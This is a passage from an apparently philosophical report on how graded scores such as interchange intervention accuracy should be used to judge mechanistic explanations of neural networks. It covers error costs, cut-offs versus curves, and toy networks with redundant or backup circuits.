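If a wrong prediction is 5 times as bad as having to do a check, an algorithm that scores 81% is just worth trusting, because its average loss is 0.95 times that of checking everything. If a wrong prediction is 20 times as bad, the average loss from trusting the same algorithm rises to 3.8 times that of checking everything.

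The engineer can do better by finding out where the algorithm fails. In the case with one odd input in ten, 19% of swaps involve an odd input. If the engineer can recognise these inputs and checks only those swaps, the average cost falls to 0.19, however expensive a mistake is. For "(p and q) or r", the algorithm fails only when "p and q" differs between the two inputs. This happens 37.5% of the time, so checking only those swaps costs 0.375. A wrong explanation can therefore still save money if the engineer knows when not to trust it, which is a good reason to set a cut-off for each kind of input rather than for the average.

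The calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, that a check always gives the right answer, and that the tested interventions resemble those the engineer will meet in use. The last assumption is the most likely to fail. Asiaee tested a network that reads handwritten digits against a simplified version that keeps 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being included in the swap, the simplified version scored 98.4%. When the chance was 50%, it scored 55.9%. If a mistake counts as a loss of 20 and a check as a loss of 1, trusting the simplified version gives an average loss of 0.32 per prediction with the mild swaps and 8.82 with the severe ones. An engineer who tested it only with mild swaps would get a score above the 95% cut-off, but would face the larger loss when making severe edits.

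Philosophers have raised two main objections to Rudner's argument, and both apply to scores. Richard Jeffrey thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them. Interpretability researchers could similarly publish a score and let others decide whether to rely on it. Isaac Levi distinguished deciding how to act from deciding what to believe, and thought that only the former depends on the costs of error. The engineer's calculation concerns how to act, so it can justify trusting an algorithm's predictions but not believing that the network follows the algorithm's steps.

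Rudner argued that even scientists who only assign probabilities accept a claim, because they accept that the probability they settle on is the right one. Katie Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics that the original argument had faults, but defends a stronger version for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because public decisions differ from private ones. A published score also depends on the researchers' earlier judgments about which interventions to test, what counts as an error and when to stop. If they tested only mild swaps, they have in effect decided, perhaps without noticing, that failures under severe ones don't matter.

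### Judging an explanation by its purpose

How serious a mistake would be is part of a broader question about what the explanation is for. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should assess a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, which is different from assessing how accurately it represents its target. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, use this view to suggest that the goals against which scientists assess their work can include social and ethical values. The seriousness of a mistake would then be part of the purpose.

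On this view, no cut-off suits every use, and some purposes require more than a high score. For example, the variable "resulting month", which scored 100% in Llama-3.1, is good enough for predicting which month the model will name after a swap, but not for explaining the model's mistakes.

A purpose is less helpful for choosing a cut-off when nobody knows it in advance. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for a purpose can be a poor test when the people who produce data are not the people who use them. The same problem could easily arise in interpretability. A research team might publish an alignment for a freely available language model without being able to choose a cut-off for how a company might use it a year later, such as to decide whether an edit to the model is safe.

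In a later handbook chapter, Parker (2024) also says that one difficulty in evaluating models is uncertainty about how to quantify their quality. This is a serious problem when the purpose is understanding, because it is hard to say how much one more step in an algorithm burdens a reader who wants to understand the network, whereas an engineer can estimate the harm from a wrong prediction.

### Publishing a curve instead of a cut-off

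Researchers can report results at several levels of accuracy and let readers choose the cut-off. Pîslar and colleagues plot the strength of their explanations against the required accuracy, so a reader who needs 95% and one who needs 90% can both use the plot. A fixed cut-off brings back the yes-or-no verdict that *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* criticises in exact abstraction. A cut-off of 95%, for example, rejects a score of 94.9% and does not distinguish 95.1% from 100%.

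Asiaee also recommends reporting scores for several kinds of intervention, from weak to strong. In one comparison, three error measures all gave scores between 94% and 99% when each unit had at most a 20% chance of being swapped. When the chance was 50%, the score was 67.4% on a measure that checks only whether the outputs agree and 57.8% on one that compares output probabilities. A reader who saw only the results for chances of 20% or less would think the choice of measure didn't matter.

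I think a curve is the best default for published research, because researchers rarely know all the ways others will use their work. But someone who has to act on the results must still decide what score is enough, and the curve still depends on which algorithms, maps and interventions the researchers included.

### Whether different purposes end the dispute

A graded score could dissolve the dispute between minimal and complete explanations, move it to the choice of a cut-off, or settle part of it. The main ideas behind the first two possibilities come from the literature. Their application to this dispute, the third possibility and all the replies were constructed for this report from published results.

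The best argument that grading dissolves the dispute starts from Geiger, Harding and Icard's general claim that good explanations suit the goals, interests, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use them. Suppose an algorithm scores 90%. A user for whom a mistake is 5 times as bad as having to check can rely on it, while an engineer for whom a mistake is 20 times as bad needs a more accurate and probably longer algorithm. They agree about the network and the score, and each would make the other's choice in the other's position, so they have nothing left to dispute.

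However, people with the same purpose can still disagree. Méloux and colleagues found two algorithms for "exclusive or" that both scored 100% on the same small network. They recommend stating the practical goals of explanations, which would help when people disagree about goals. But two people who both want to know which steps this network follows could still prefer different algorithms, and no cut-off would rule out only one of them.

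An explanation can also score high enough for someone's purpose and still make a false claim about the network. For the network that computes "(p and q) or r", a score of 78% may be good enough for someone who only wants rough predictions, but the claim that the place in layer 7 holds the final answer is still false. A critic who points this out isn't asking for a higher cut-off. Grading resolves a disagreement only when both sides accept the explanation's claims about the network and differ over how much error they can tolerate.

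### Whether the cut-off is the old question again

According to the second answer, people who choose a cut-off are still deciding how much an explanation may leave out. The best argument for this comes from the network that behaves like the comparison circuit except on one pair of different objects. Anyone explaining that network has to choose between the plain circuit and an exact one with the exception written into it.

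Suppose that the exception applies only to the second pair in the input, that the order of objects within a pair matters, and that all inputs are equally likely. With n possible objects, there are n² possible second pairs, and one of them is the exception. An intervention on either variable fails whenever the exceptional pair determines B2, so the plain circuit scores 1 − 1/n².

| Number of possible objects | Plain circuit | Circuit with the exception |
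|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 3 | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 100% |

How common the exception is affects the score, but not the main reasons for preferring the plain circuit, such as its simplicity. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that if a larger system around the network treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it, the plain circuit describes an ideal the network is moving toward. They also point out that, on many philosophical accounts, something can represent a fact only if it can also misrepresent it. This favours the plain circuit, in which B2 misrepresents the exceptional pair as equal.

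Someone who accepts these reasons could prefer the plain circuit even if it scored 75%, while someone who wants a complete account could reject it even at 99.99%. Each would choose a cut-off that fits the view they already hold, so the score would not give either of them a reason to change their mind.

One could reply that a cut-off can come from costs that both sides can estimate, as in the engineer's rule, rather than from someone's view of explanation. If a mistake costs 20 times as much as a check, the plain circuit is accurate enough to use with ten objects but not with two, whatever anyone thinks about misrepresentation. Nobody could have drawn that line before there was a score. This is progress on when to rely on a simple explanation. But by Levi's distinction, the rule doesn't determine which circuit explains the network better, so the second answer is right about that part of the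 dispute.

### What a score can rule out

The third answer is that a score settles some questions about an explanation but not others. The OR network with two identical chains, C1 and C2, is a good test because people who want the smallest circuit keep only one chain, while those who want every contributing part keep both. The input is 0 or 1, each chain passes it on unchanged, and the network outputs 1 if either chain carries a 1.

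If an algorithm has one variable, V, which copies the input and determines the output, then an interchange intervention on V should always produce the source input's value. The table compares this prediction with the network's output when V stands for C1 alone and when it stands for both chains.

| Base | Source | Prediction | Output after swapping C1 | Output after swapping C1 and C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
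| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With C1 alone, IIA is 75%, because the swap fails in the third row, where C2 still carries the 1 from the base. With both chains, IIA is 100%. C1 is a perfectly faithful circuit by itself, but the claim that it alone carries the answer is false, and we can see this from the score without choosing a purpose or a philosophy of explanation. On this point, the people who want an explanation to include every contributing part are right.

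The score does not settle how finely to divide those parts. A second algorithm copies the input to two variables, V1 and V2, and outputs 1 if either is 1. If V1 stands for C1 and V2 for C2, this algorithm also scores 100%, whether the experimenter swaps one variable or both. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's output, not its variables, rules or causal graph. IIA therefore gives no reason to prefer one variable over two.

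A reader who wants the shortest account of the network can choose the algorithm with one variable, but predicting what happens when only one chain changes requires two. Cases in which the chains disagree never lower the shorter algorithm's score, because its alignment can't translate them and the test therefore leaves them out.

There are two replies to the claim that the score settles which parts matter. One is that an explanation can omit the chain and still pass the cut-off. The failure in the table occurs only when the base is 1 and the source is 0, which is rare if most inputs are 0.

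| Share of inputs that are 1 | IIA with C1 alone | IIA of a swap with no effect | Adjusted score with C1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 82% | 50% |
| 5% | 95.25% | 90.5% | 50% |

If only 5% of inputs are 1, C1 alone passes a 95% cut-off, although the network is the same. The adjusted score stays at 50%, because swapping C1 always fails half as often as a swap with no effect. Comparing alignments also helps, because adding C2 raises the score to 100% in every row, which shows that C1 was not the whole explanation. Researchers can therefore answer this reply by looking at more than the raw score.

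The other reply is harder to answer. Suppose C2 is a backup that does nothing until C1 stops sending a signal and then takes over, much as other heads in GPT-2 small took over when Wang and colleagues knocked out the main ones. An interchange intervention always gives C1 a value that it produces on some input, so C2 never takes over, and C1 alone scores 100%. Someone who wants the explanation to include C2 would also have to test the network with C1 knocked out. Before calculating a score, people have to decide whether the explanation should cover a damaged network, and therefore whether to include that test.
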